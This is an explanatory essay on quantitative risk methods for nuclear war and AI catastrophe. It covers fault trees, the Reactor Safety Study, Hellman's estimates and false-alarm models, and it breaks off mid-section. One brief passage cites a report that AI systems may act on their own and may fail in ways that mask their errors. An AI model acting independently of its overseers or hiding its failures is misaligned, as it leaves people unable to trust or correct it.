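# Quantitative risk analysis of global catastrophe from artificial intelligence and nuclear war

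## What risk analysis measures, and why these two risks are hard to measure

Quantitative risk analysis puts numbers on harms that may or may not happen. Its main techniques come from the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century. Researchers have since applied them to global catastrophes, events that do serious harm to human civilisation worldwide. These include existential catastrophes, the worst cases, in which humanity goes extinct or never recovers from a collapse or loss of control. *Risk & Decision Analysis*, an overview by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), lists artificial intelligence and nuclear war as the two subjects to which the institute has mainly applied these techniques. It describes global catastrophe as complex, extreme and unprecedented. These two risks are hard to measure mainly because they lack precedent. No large nuclear war has taken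 place and no advanced AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can calculate a yearly rate from past cases.

### Three questions and a curve

Much of the field still starts from the definition of risk in Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). On their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The risk is the full set of triplets R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ is a scenario, or possible course of events, pᵢ is its probability, and xᵢ is a measure of the damage.

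Here is such a list for an imaginary chemical plant, with figures invented for illustration.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least that many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 10% | 1 | 11.01% |
| Fire | 1% | 20 | 1.01% |
| Toxic cloud over the town | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.01% |

Each figure in the last column is the sum of the probabilities from the bottom row up to that row. Plotted against the number of deaths, these sums form a staircase that descends from left to right. With many scenarios, the steps approach a smooth line, which Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve. For any level of harm, the curve gives the chance of a year at least that bad.

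Expected loss reduces the curve to one number, the sum of each scenario's probability multiplied by its harm: 0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1.3 deaths a year. Its unit depends on the units of probability and harm. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk* uses damage in money and probability per year, which gives a risk in euros per year. GCRI describes probability times severity as the common way to quantify risk.

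Kaplan and Garrick considered that formula misleading. A road on which 1.3 people die in an average year has the same expected loss as the imaginary plant, but the plant kills nobody in roughly nine years out of ten and kills most of a town about once in ten thousand years. They preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, and to keep the whole curve. If two curves cross, neither risk is larger at every level of consequence.

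The single number also depends heavily on one uncertain probability. More than three quarters of those 1.3 deaths come from the toxic cloud, the one scenario that is probably absent from the plant's own records. If the true chance of the cloud is one in a thousand rather than one in ten thousand, the expected loss rises to 10.3 deaths. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that very large outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Any estimate of catastrophic risk expressed as an expected loss has this weakness.

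### Fault trees and event trees

When analysts cannot get the probability of a disaster from records, they break the disaster into smaller events, give each event a probability and combine the probabilities. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, uses two kinds of diagram.

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward to its causes. Causes meet at an AND gate if all of them must occur, and at an OR gate if any one is enough. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, gave the example of two open valves in parallel, whose failures feed an AND gate because both valves must fail before the flow stops.

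As an example, again with invented numbers, suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps that share a power supply. Each pump has a 1% chance of failing when the operators need it, and the power supply has a 0.05% chance. Cooling stops if both pumps fail or if the power fails. At the AND gate, the pumps' probabilities multiply to give 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The OR gate combines this with the power failure to give 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0006. (With probabilities this small, addition gives practically the same answer.) An engineer deciding whether to buy a third pump can see that it would lower the total only to about 0.0005, because most of the risk comes from the power supply.

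Multiplying the probabilities at the AND gate is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause, such as a flood or a botched repair, that also disables the other pump. The chance of losing both is then about 0.001, ten times the earlier figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is easy to overlook, and an analysis that leaves it out makes a system appear far safer than it is.

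An event tree runs forward from a first event through the successes and failures that may follow. Say that a large pipe breaks once in a thousand reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. Emergency cooling works 99 times in 100. If it fails the fuel melts, and the containment building then holds nine times in ten. These are invented figures as well. The tree has three ends:

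- the cooling works: 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 a year;
- the fuel melts but the building holds: 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.000009 a year;
- the fuel melts and radioactive material escapes: 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year.

Analysts can combine the two diagrams. A fault tree can give the probability that emergency cooling fails, and the event tree then shows what could follow. Each path through the event tree is a scenario with a probability, and it becomes a row in Kaplan and Garrick's table once the analyst adds the resulting harm.

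### From a yearly rate to a chance over decades

The figures at the ends of the tree are annual rates: the expected number of events of a given kind per year. For an annual rate λ, the chance of at least one event in T years is

1 − exp(−λT).

Suppose an event occurs at a constant rate of λ per year, and divide a period of T years into n short pieces. The probability that the event doesn't occur in a given piece is 1 − λT/n. The probability that it doesn't occur in any of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as n grows, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − exp(−λT). At a rate of 0.1% a year, the chance over a century is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 10%. At 1% a year, it is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%, rather than the 100% you would get by multiplying 1% by 100.

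The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. If the rate changes from year to year, the sum of the yearly rates replaces λT. An analyst who finds rates of 0.1% and 1% a year equally plausible should calculate the century-long probability for each and average the two, which gives about 36%. Putting the average rate of 0.55% into the formula gives 42%, which is too high.

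### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

American regulators were the first to apply all this on a large scale. A 1957 government study had put an upper bound on the damage from a big reactor accident, but experts at the time did not think its probability could be estimated. By 1971 NASA and the aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees that could be used for reactors. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, some officials of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to use them to prove that reactors were safe. The commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's technical advisers, liked the plan but wondered whether the commission dared attempt it yet.

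The project took three years and $3 million, and produced the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). It was published by the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the older body's regulatory work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system. Rasmussen's team faced a difficulty familiar to people who study AI or nuclear war, because no commercial reactor had ever suffered a core melt. The only direct evidence was several hundred reactor-years without one, which only set an upper limit on the probability. The team had to draw the rest from data on components, simplified models and engineers' judgement.

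Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its members included past critics and past defenders of the study. The group judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the stated uncertainty, a factor of 5, was too small. It blamed thin data, poor statistics and the handling of common-cause failures, and declined to offer a better figure.

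The reviewers objected to one calculation more than most. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail together. It put the chance of a single rod failing at one in ten thousand. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one in a hundred single-rod failures also involves the other two, all three fail once in a million attempts. The team took the geometric mean of these two bounds, which is one in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same bounds is about 500 times higher, and nothing in the data justified choosing one kind of average over the other.

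Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, an industry rebuttal, concluded that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12. It also found the error bounds too narrow by a factor of 13, which supports the reviewers' main point. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, cites a milder industry view that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so.

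In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review. In a policy statement (circulated by Lewis, 1979), it withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In a 1975 press release, the NRC had told the public that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

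Two months later, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. The study had named small losses of coolant and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and the accident involved both. Half a year earlier, the reviewers had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing it as important to licensing and reactor design. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers but did not validate its estimate of the total risk, since an analyst can be right about which failures matter most and still be far wrong about how often they will happen.

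### Two meanings of probability

A probability already seems to be a statement of confidence, so it is odd to complain that the study overstated its confidence in one. Kaplan and Garrick, who mention the Lewis review, resolved this by separating two meanings of "probability". They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, and kept "probability" for a degree of belief, expressed as a number. They defined the scale for that number with a lottery. Someone about to draw blindly from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 has a certain confidence of drawing 632 or lower, and "probability 0.632" means that same degree of confidence about anything, including a horse race.

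Imagine a bent coin that nobody has yet tossed. The outcome of the next toss is uncertain because tosses vary by chance, and no amount of study will change that. This is called aleatory uncertainty. The coin's long-run frequency of heads is also uncertain, but only from lack of knowledge, and a few hundred tosses would remove most of that uncertainty, which is called epistemic. A risk analysis should therefore present a family of curves to show how uncertain the frequencies themselves are. One of them might be the curve that the analyst is 90% confident the true frequencies do not exceed. The Lewis group objected that Rasmussen's curves lay too close together, which understated the epistemic uncertainty.

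The risk theorist Terje Aven (2010) treats probabilities in repeatable situations as unknown frequencies and uses degrees of belief to express uncertainty about those frequencies. In unique situations, he uses only degrees of belief. "A 1% chance of nuclear war this year" can only be a degree of belief, because this year happens once.

Researchers disagree about whether such beliefs should be given numbers. Kaplan and Garrick held that when data run short "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". According to *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, Stirling argued in 2007 that risk assessment without strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes is irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading. The Lewis group advised giving bounds in such cases and leaving out the single best figure. GCRI also takes a middle position, quantifying a risk only where it sees a sufficiently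 rigorous basis. Kaplan and Garrick establish that one can always write down a probability, but this falls far short of showing that the number is worth acting on. The Lewis group's advice to publish a range is easier to defend.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting degrees of belief from people. An organiser defines the event and the period exactly, chooses people with relevant knowledge, asks each for a probability and often for a range and reasons, and usually combines the answers by some rule. The Lewis group defended the use of such judgements by pointing to final racetrack odds, which are only opinion but match the results remarkably well over the long run. Bettors, however, have thousands of races to learn from. The group also noted that Rasmussen's team had given personal probabilities only for single steps towards a core melt, not for the melt as a whole. It saw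 a danger of very large errors where there was no experience at all, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. Experts who give a probability of AI catastrophe this century also have no experience of such an event.

### Why AI and nuclear war are harder cases than reactors

Reactor analysts could draw on the records of many reactors. By 1978 the largest commercial ones had accumulated some 300 reactor-years of operation, and naval reactors, of doubtful relevance, about 2,000 more. Analysts of global catastrophe have only one world to observe, so they gain only one year of evidence per year. Roughly eighty years have passed since 1945 without a nuclear war. If the annual rate had been a constant 1%, the chance of such a record would have been 45%. At 0.1% it would have been 92%. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, which is too little to overturn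 a strong prior opinion either way. It is strong evidence against a constant rate of 5%, under which the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war is about 2%. Advanced AI has no comparable record. Nor can anyone test a component of these risks, such as a head of state's decision to launch, a thousand times, as a valve maker can test a valve.

People also respond to the analysis. Publishing a valve's failure rate does not change it, but a government that learns of a weak point in its warning system may repair it, which puts the estimate out of date. An adversary can read the same document and target the weak point. The probabilities along a branch are then no longer independent, because someone is choosing the branch. With AI, the system under study may itself be one of the actors. Jackson and colleagues observe that the established frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers with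 fairly stable characteristics and do not account for AI systems acting on their own. They add that large language models can fail in ways that mask the errors in their output, which makes failures difficult even to count.

The technology also keeps changing, so a constant λ is at best a convenient approximation. Even reactors differed enough to cause problems. Rasmussen's team examined two in detail and extended the results to about a hundred. The Lewis group objected that many of the hundred lacked an automatic pump trip, a device that had cut the calculated chance of one kind of meltdown by a factor of ten in one of the two reactors studied. If one device can make that much difference between reactors of the same generation, failure data from one AI system are weak evidence about a more capable successor, and a rate from the Cold War is weak evidence about a crisis between differently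 armed states.

A risk analysis can also omit scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics raised this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, and Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts could add a row labelled "other" to the table and estimate its probability as they would for any other row. The evidence is that no unlisted scenario has occurred so far, since any that had would already be on the list. Analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, to estimate the probability from that fact. The reply is a good one for reactors, where years of operation without surprises provide some evidence. Even for reactors, the Lewis group called full completeness impossible, and some of its members admitted to "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

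The same row is much harder to fill in for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify and bound how their systems fail, but that this can't be done for general-purpose AI working in open-ended environments. There are few years of relevant experience, and they come from systems less capable than the ones in question. Bayes' theorem still applies, but with so little evidence, the updated probability of "other" stays close to the analyst's initial estimate.

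## Estimating the yearly chance of nuclear war from crises that ended in peace

In 2008 Martin Hellman, a retired professor of electrical engineering at Stanford University, searched the literature for an estimate of how often nuclear deterrence fails and found none. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a devastating reply, and Hellman defined its failure as a full-scale nuclear war. In "Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence", an article for the magazine of an American engineering honour society, he estimated the failure rate at 0.02% to 0.5% a year. His main evidence was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove the nuclear missiles it had placed there.

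### Four steps to a full-scale war

Hellman considered only one way a war could start, a crisis over Cuba, and broke it into four steps. He explained his inputs in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for a course he taught at Stanford University in 2012.

| Step | Input | Basis | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | three such events in 50 years | 6% a year |
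| It grows into a major crisis | 1/3 | one of the three did | 2% a year |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10% to 50% | judgement | 0.2% to 1% a year |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | judgement | 0.02% to 0.5% a year |

Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so Hellman could multiply them without assuming that the steps are independent.

The first of the three events was the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, which helped cause the 1962 crisis. The second came in the 1980s, when President Reagan threatened to blockade Cuba again while placing new missiles in Western Europe. The third was the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe, which in Hellman's view came close to causing a crisis and still might. Leaders may have learned from 1962, which would make one in three too high now. Hellman answered that the two later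 events would not have happened if leaders had learned enough, and he assumed that the two considerations cancel out.

Hellman had no cases to count for the third step, so he relied on participants' statements. President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought they were about 1%, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. These statements support a range of 1% to 50%. Hellman raised the bottom to 10% because the optimists had been unaware of two dangers. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and at least one captain considered firing his when American destroyers forced him to the surface. Soviet troops on the island also had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel the invasion that several of Kennedy's advisers were urging.

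There is even less evidence for the fourth step. Kennedy may have meant full-scale war when he gave his odds, in which case the third step already covers it and the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war is 0.2% to 1%. Hellman kept the extra step, with the same range of 10% to 50%, to avoid seeming alarmist. Even with that step included, a child born today would have a 1.5% to about 33% chance of experiencing a full-scale nuclear war. He compared the yearly risk to that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophic failure.

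### Where the spread comes from

The top of Hellman's range is 25 times the bottom. The whole spread comes from the two judgements, which each contribute a factor of five, because he gave the historical inputs no range. Seth Baum of GCRI objects in his 2018 review of the field, *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, that those inputs are uncertain too. Hellman conceded that one could argue for a rate of Cuban crises anywhere from 1% to 4% a year. Using that range in the table gives 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold spread.

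The count of three events cancels out, since 3/50 × 1/3 = 1/50, so the estimate rests on a single crisis in fifty years. At the usual 95% confidence level, one event in fifty years is compatible with any constant rate between about 0.05% and 11% a year, a factor of more than 200. The input that Hellman treated as the firmest is therefore the least certain. He later preferred to estimate the rate of major crises as a single number, reasoning that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

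The bottom of the range also depends on Hellman's reasons for setting Bundy's estimate aside. With Bundy's 1% in the third row, the bottom falls to 0.002% a year. Hellman was right that Bundy didn't know about the torpedoes, but Kennedy didn't know about them either, so the hidden dangers don't show that Kennedy was the better judge. They are a reason to think that the true odds were higher than an informed person would have guessed at the time.

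Hellman called his result a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war, such as a crisis in Europe or a false alarm in a warning system. This reasoning holds only if the inputs for the Cuban route are not too high.

### What eighty-one years without nuclear use can show

One can also ignore the crises and count years. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which makes 81 years with no events. If the yearly chance is constant but unknown, Bayes' theorem gives an estimate of

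(k + a) / (n + a + b),

where n is the number of years and k the number of years with nuclear use. The numbers a and b describe the analyst's prior, meaning what the analyst believed before looking at the record. They work like imaginary years of experience, a of them with nuclear use and b without.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession sets both parameters of the prior to 1, which gives an estimate of 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. The Jeffreys prior sets both to one half, which gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. Statisticians like the Jeffreys prior because it amounts to the same prior whether one works with probabilities, odds or some other scale. The table also includes two priors for someone who already thought nuclear use unlikely.

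| Prior (a, b) | Estimate before the record | Estimate after 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace (1, 1) | 50% a year | 1.2% a year |
| Jeffreys (½, ½) | 50% a year | 0.6% a year |
| Sceptical (1, 99) | 1% a year | 0.55% a year |
| Very sceptical (1, 999) | 0.1% a year | 0.09% a year |

Since k is zero, the numerator is just a, a number the analyst made up, and halving it roughly halves the estimate. The record contributes only the 81 in the denominator, which lowers the estimate a lot if the prior is worth two imaginary years and very little if it is worth a thousand. The two textbook priors also assume that nuclear weapons would be used in half of all years, which nobody believed in 1945. They are reasonable conventions for someone who knows nothing about nuclear war, but people do know something about it.

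Calculating an upper bound on the rate doesn't require a prior. At a constant rate λ, the chance of 81 years without an event is exp(−81λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3.7% a year. At any higher rate, the actual record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so 3.7% is the 95% upper bound. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3.7%, a claim that would require a prior. The record provides no lower bound, because a rate of zero fits it perfectly.

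All these figures are for any use of a nuclear weapon in war, so the comparable figure in Hellman's table is the 0.2% to 1% in the third row. The two methods roughly agree, but each allows such a wide range that disagreement was unlikely.

### Adding the near misses

A record without disasters can hide considerable danger. Concorde had no fatal crash until July 2000, so by that measure it was safer than any ordinary airliner. After a single crash it became statistically the most dangerous airliner in service, because the fleet had made so few flights. Hellman's 2021 book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that the danger had been visible before the crash. Concorde's tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than one in ten of those failures had punctured a fuel tank, which is how the fatal accident began. Hellman compares each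 year of nuclear peace to a coin toss that came down tails, where heads would have meant nuclear war. Some tosses landed at once, but in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, the coin teetered on its edge. That is a reason to think the yearly chance of war is higher than the unbroken peace alone would suggest.

The comparison with Concorde is fair in principle, but the data on nuclear crises are much worse. Airlines can count tyre failures, which are much alike, while major nuclear crises are few and differ in kind. Hellman admits that it is often hard to tell which of two crises was more dangerous. In one of his examples, at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an order from his American superior because he feared it would lead to combat with Russian troops. Hellman suggests a rough starting figure of 50% for the chance that the British general would have agreed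 with the order, based on a sample of two officers, one of whom agreed with it.

By 2020 Hellman had moved to a simpler estimate, which he sent to the National Academies committee carrying out a study of nuclear risk that Congress had ordered. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) estimates the yearly risk only to the nearest power of ten. A rate of 10% a year is too high, because the chance of surviving sixty years would be less than one in 500. Hellman also thought 0.1% was too low. That left 1% a year, by which he meant anything from about 0.3% to 3%.

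The upper limit is sound, but the lower one isn't. In the 2021 chapter, Hellman argues that 0.1% a year is too low because, at the present pace, a thousand years would include about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. But a constant rate of 0.1% a year already implies a 63% chance of war within a thousand years, so his argument doesn't rule out that rate.

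One major crisis in 66 years is a rate of about 1.5% a year, and Hellman (2022) put the chance of such a crisis becoming a full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%. At exactly 10%, the chance of full-scale war from major crises is 0.15% a year. For that chance to reach 1% a year, two in three major crises would have to end in full-scale war, a higher share than Kennedy's most pessimistic figure for the missile crisis. Smaller crises and false alarms may make up the difference, but Hellman doesn't estimate their contribution. His evidence about major crises supports a few tenths of a percent a year better than it supports 1%.

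### Is the rate constant?

The risk of nuclear war has varied over time. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years since 1955, which he takes as the start of nuclear deterrence. One month is 0.13% of that time, so the risk that month would have been more than 79 times the monthly average.

The record of wars can't reveal such changes. Neither half of the 81 years contains any nuclear use, and each half on its own rules out only constant rates above about 7% a year. The rate could have fallen a great deal after the Cold War, or risen, without changing the count.

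In one imaginary history, the risk of nuclear war is 0.5% in each of the 81 years. In another, one month carries a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and the rest of the period carries none. The chance of getting through all 81 years without nuclear war is about 67% in both, so the record can't be used to distinguish them. Yet someone in the first history should expect a 0.5% risk next year, while in the second the risk is zero unless another such month is coming. The record limits only the sum of the yearly rates, so estimating next year's risk from that sum requires assumptions about how the risk varies over time.

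Hellman defends the constant rate by arguing that nobody can say when the next dangerous period will come, so an average is the best available forecast. This is reasonable for a distant decade, but less so for next year, about which people know a fair amount. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026), a lecture by a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, lists several recent changes: the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, China's nuclear force has more than tripled, and in 2025 India and Pakistan fought the first large-scale air battle between nuclear-armed states. These changes can't be converted into a number, but they suggest that the average rate over the past 81 years is too low for the present.

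Another problem with treating nuclear attacks as events that recur at some rate is that the first use of a nuclear weapon, and the reaction to it, would greatly change the odds of a second (Scouras, 2021, *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*). The formulas above can therefore describe at most the time until the first use.

### The anthropic shadow

All of these calculations treat survival as evidence of safety. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this is a mistake when the disaster would have left nobody to record it. They discuss natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, whose frequency scientists estimate from Earth's history. But observers exist only where no event has wiped out them or their ancestors, so the worst events are missing from any history they can study. Estimates based on that history will be systematically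 too low.

The same reasoning applies to nuclear war. If there were a thousand planets like the Earth of 1945, and any nuclear war would kill everyone on the planet where it happened, about 922 planets would survive for 81 years at a rate of 0.1% a year, and about 17 at a rate of 5%. Historians on every surviving planet would find no nuclear war in their records. According to the argument, people who could only ever observe such a record learn nothing about the rate from it, so the upper bound of 3.7% no longer holds.

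The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that nobody could observe some histories, but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record in the way that survivorship bias does. A simple case shows why one might agree. A skydiver who has made 500 jumps with the same parachute has good evidence that it works, although she could not have lived to observe a fatal failure. Her survival is evidence because, before the first jump, she could have predicted that she would probably survive all 500 with a good parachute and probably wouldn't with a bad one.

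Survivorship bias requires someone to select the survivors. If a journalist interviews only living skydivers, their survival shows nothing about parachutes, because the journalist would have found living skydivers anyway. Nobody selected the Earth in this way. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that in a large enough universe some civilisation would survive whatever the rate of catastrophe, and that "we" are whoever did. But this reply uses only the fact that some civilisation survived and discards the more specific fact that this one did. People who reason about their own existence in unusual ways may still want to discard that fact. For everyone else, 81 years of survival is modest evidence that the yearly chance of nuclear war is low.

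Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow argument should make only a small correction for it when estimating the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that a fraction q of nuclear wars would leave no observers, and that survivors would remember the rest. Given that observers exist, the chance of a record with no nuclear war is then exp(−(1 − q)λT), and the upper bound becomes 3.7% divided by (1 − q). The bound rises to 4.1% a year if one nuclear war in ten would kill everyone, and to 7.4% if half would. The argument removes the bound only if every nuclear war, however small, would lead to extinction, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not cause it.

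### Odds given by leaders and agencies

Kennedy's odds, which appear in almost every discussion of this subject, come from a book that his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen published in 1965. Kennedy did not say whether "war" meant nuclear or conventional war. The odds also depended partly on Kennedy himself, since he would decide whether to bomb or invade. A president who believes the odds of war are one in three will presumably take more care, which lowers them.

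The more recent figure is conditional. According to Bunn, American agencies estimated in 2022 that there was a 50% chance of President Putin using nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, though this is sometimes retold as a 50% chance of nuclear war. The overall probability is 50% multiplied by the chance that the counteroffensive would get that far. If that chance was 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the overall probability was 10%. The Ukrainian advance stopped short of Crimea, so the absence of a nuclear strike doesn't count against the agencies' estimate. Their estimate was for the use of a weapon in a crisis, the third step in Hellman's scheme, rather than for full-scale war.

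The peaceful outcome in 1962 does little to show whether Kennedy or Bundy was right. Kennedy's lower estimate of the risk implied a 67% chance of peace and Bundy's implied 99%, so the outcome favours Bundy's estimate by only about three to two. Eight such crises would all have to end peacefully to favour it by more than twenty to one, and nuclear crises are too rare to provide that much evidence.

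Some analysts combine the figures anyway. Baum describes a 2013 study by Carl Lundgren that used Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates to put the chance of nuclear war in 1962 at 21.3%, and estimated a 61% chance over the whole Cold War. Baum objects that many of the study's other inputs are Lundgren's personal estimates, which readers can't easily assess, and that it gives no uncertainty for any of them. The 21.3% is the arithmetic mean of Bundy's 1% and the middle of Kennedy's range, about 42%. Their geometric mean is 6.5%. Rasmussen's team had to choose between the same two kinds of average for the control rods, and there is no better reason here to prefer one to the other.

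These statements are still some evidence, because people with access to the intelligence of the day, and in Kennedy's case with control over the decision, thought nuclear war was a real possibility. Disclosures since then have mostly made 1962 look more dangerous than the participants knew. An estimate of one in ten thousand for the chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear war would be hard to defend. But we can't tell from the statements whether the right figure is 5% or 40%, and the yearly estimate is proportional to that figure. If one such crisis happens every fifty years, Lundgren's average gives a risk of nuclear war of about 0.4% a year, and the geometric mean gives 0.13%.

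## Fault trees for nuclear war started by a false alarm

Hellman estimated the risk from crises that escalate and left out wars that begin with a false alarm. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fault tree for such wars between the United States and Russia. They call a nuclear war inadvertent if a government wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches missiles in what it believes is a counterattack. The tree excludes both deliberate first strikes and launches that no leader ordered.

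### From a sensor to the president

The chain starts at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. When one kind of sensor, satellite or radar, picks up a possible launch, the staff hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If the other kind of sensor confirms the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If NORAD then has high confidence in the warning, it calls a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president and the defence secretary. They must make any decision to launch before incoming warheads could prevent a coordinated reply. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian procedures are roughly equivalent.

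For most links they chose a range of possible values instead of a single number. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the yearly chance of war. They repeated this 10,000 times.

| Link | Input | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conferences | 43 to 255 a year | American counts, 1977–83 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | none or two a year | American counts, 1977–83 |
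| One of these becomes a Missile Attack Conference in calm times | 1/(n + 2) on average, after n Threat Assessment Conferences | Laplace's rule, assuming it has never happened |
| The leader launches in calm times | 1/3 on average | Laplace's rule, one case without a launch |
| The leader launches in a crisis | anything from 0 to 1 | no cases |
| A crisis begins | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's count of crises |
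| The crisis lasts | 13 to 30 days | the Cuban missile crisis |

Only the top two rows are based on counts of alarms. There were 999 display conferences and six threat assessment conferences in the seven years. These counts are public, but NORAD has released no newer ones since the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to assume that the rates had not changed much in thirty years.

The leader's decision rests almost entirely on judgement. In their online *Appendix and Supplement*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) match two Russian incidents to the American conferences. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported missiles. They treat this as a threat assessment that went no further. In 1995 the Russian warning system mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible Trident missile from an American submarine, and the warning reached the Russian leadership, which did not launch.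 Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which a false alarm led a leader on either side to consider an immediate nuclear reply. With no launches in one case, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-three chance of launch the next time.

That figure is startling for a decision made in peacetime, and the authors concede that the weakness of their method may be most obvious here. Some earlier models went further. Baum reports that Bernard Bereanu, a Romanian researcher who published some of the first in the early 1980s, assumed that a government would always launch if it could not resolve an alarm in time. Baum objects that people held back in both 1983 and 1995 because they suspected an error they could not yet confirm.

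### How little the alarm counts matter in calm times

A rough calculation with averages explains the calm-period estimate. If each country had six threat assessment conferences every seven years, they would have had about 63 in total over the 37 years the model covers. Laplace's rule then gives each new conference a 1/65 chance of reaching the leader. At 1.7 threat assessment conferences a year, this makes about 0.026 attack conferences a year. If each has a one-in-three chance of leading to a launch, the probability of launch is 0.9% a year.

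Suppose there had been only half as many of these conferences throughout the record. The chance that any one of them reaches the leader rises to 1/34, because fewer have passed harmlessly, and the result is still about 0.85% a year. The alarm count almost cancels out, so the result depends mostly on the length of the record, 37 years, and the one-in-three guess. Barrett and colleagues noticed this effect in their own results, where cutting the assumed alarm rates reduced the estimated risk less than proportionally.

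The third row of the table is also inconsistent with the fourth. The authors count 1995 as an attack conference when they estimate the leader's choice, but they use the formula for an event that has never happened when they estimate how often a warning reaches that stage. Counting 1995 in both places would about double the rough figure for calm times.

### Why a short crisis can carry half the risk

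Normally a warning needs support from both satellites and radar. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence (the current view of how likely an attack is). Positive signs from any two justified high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence is already positive, which satisfies one input to the AND gate that protects against false alarms, so one faulty sensor can supply the second. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, and in a crisis it would have treated an unexplained outage as a sign of attack.

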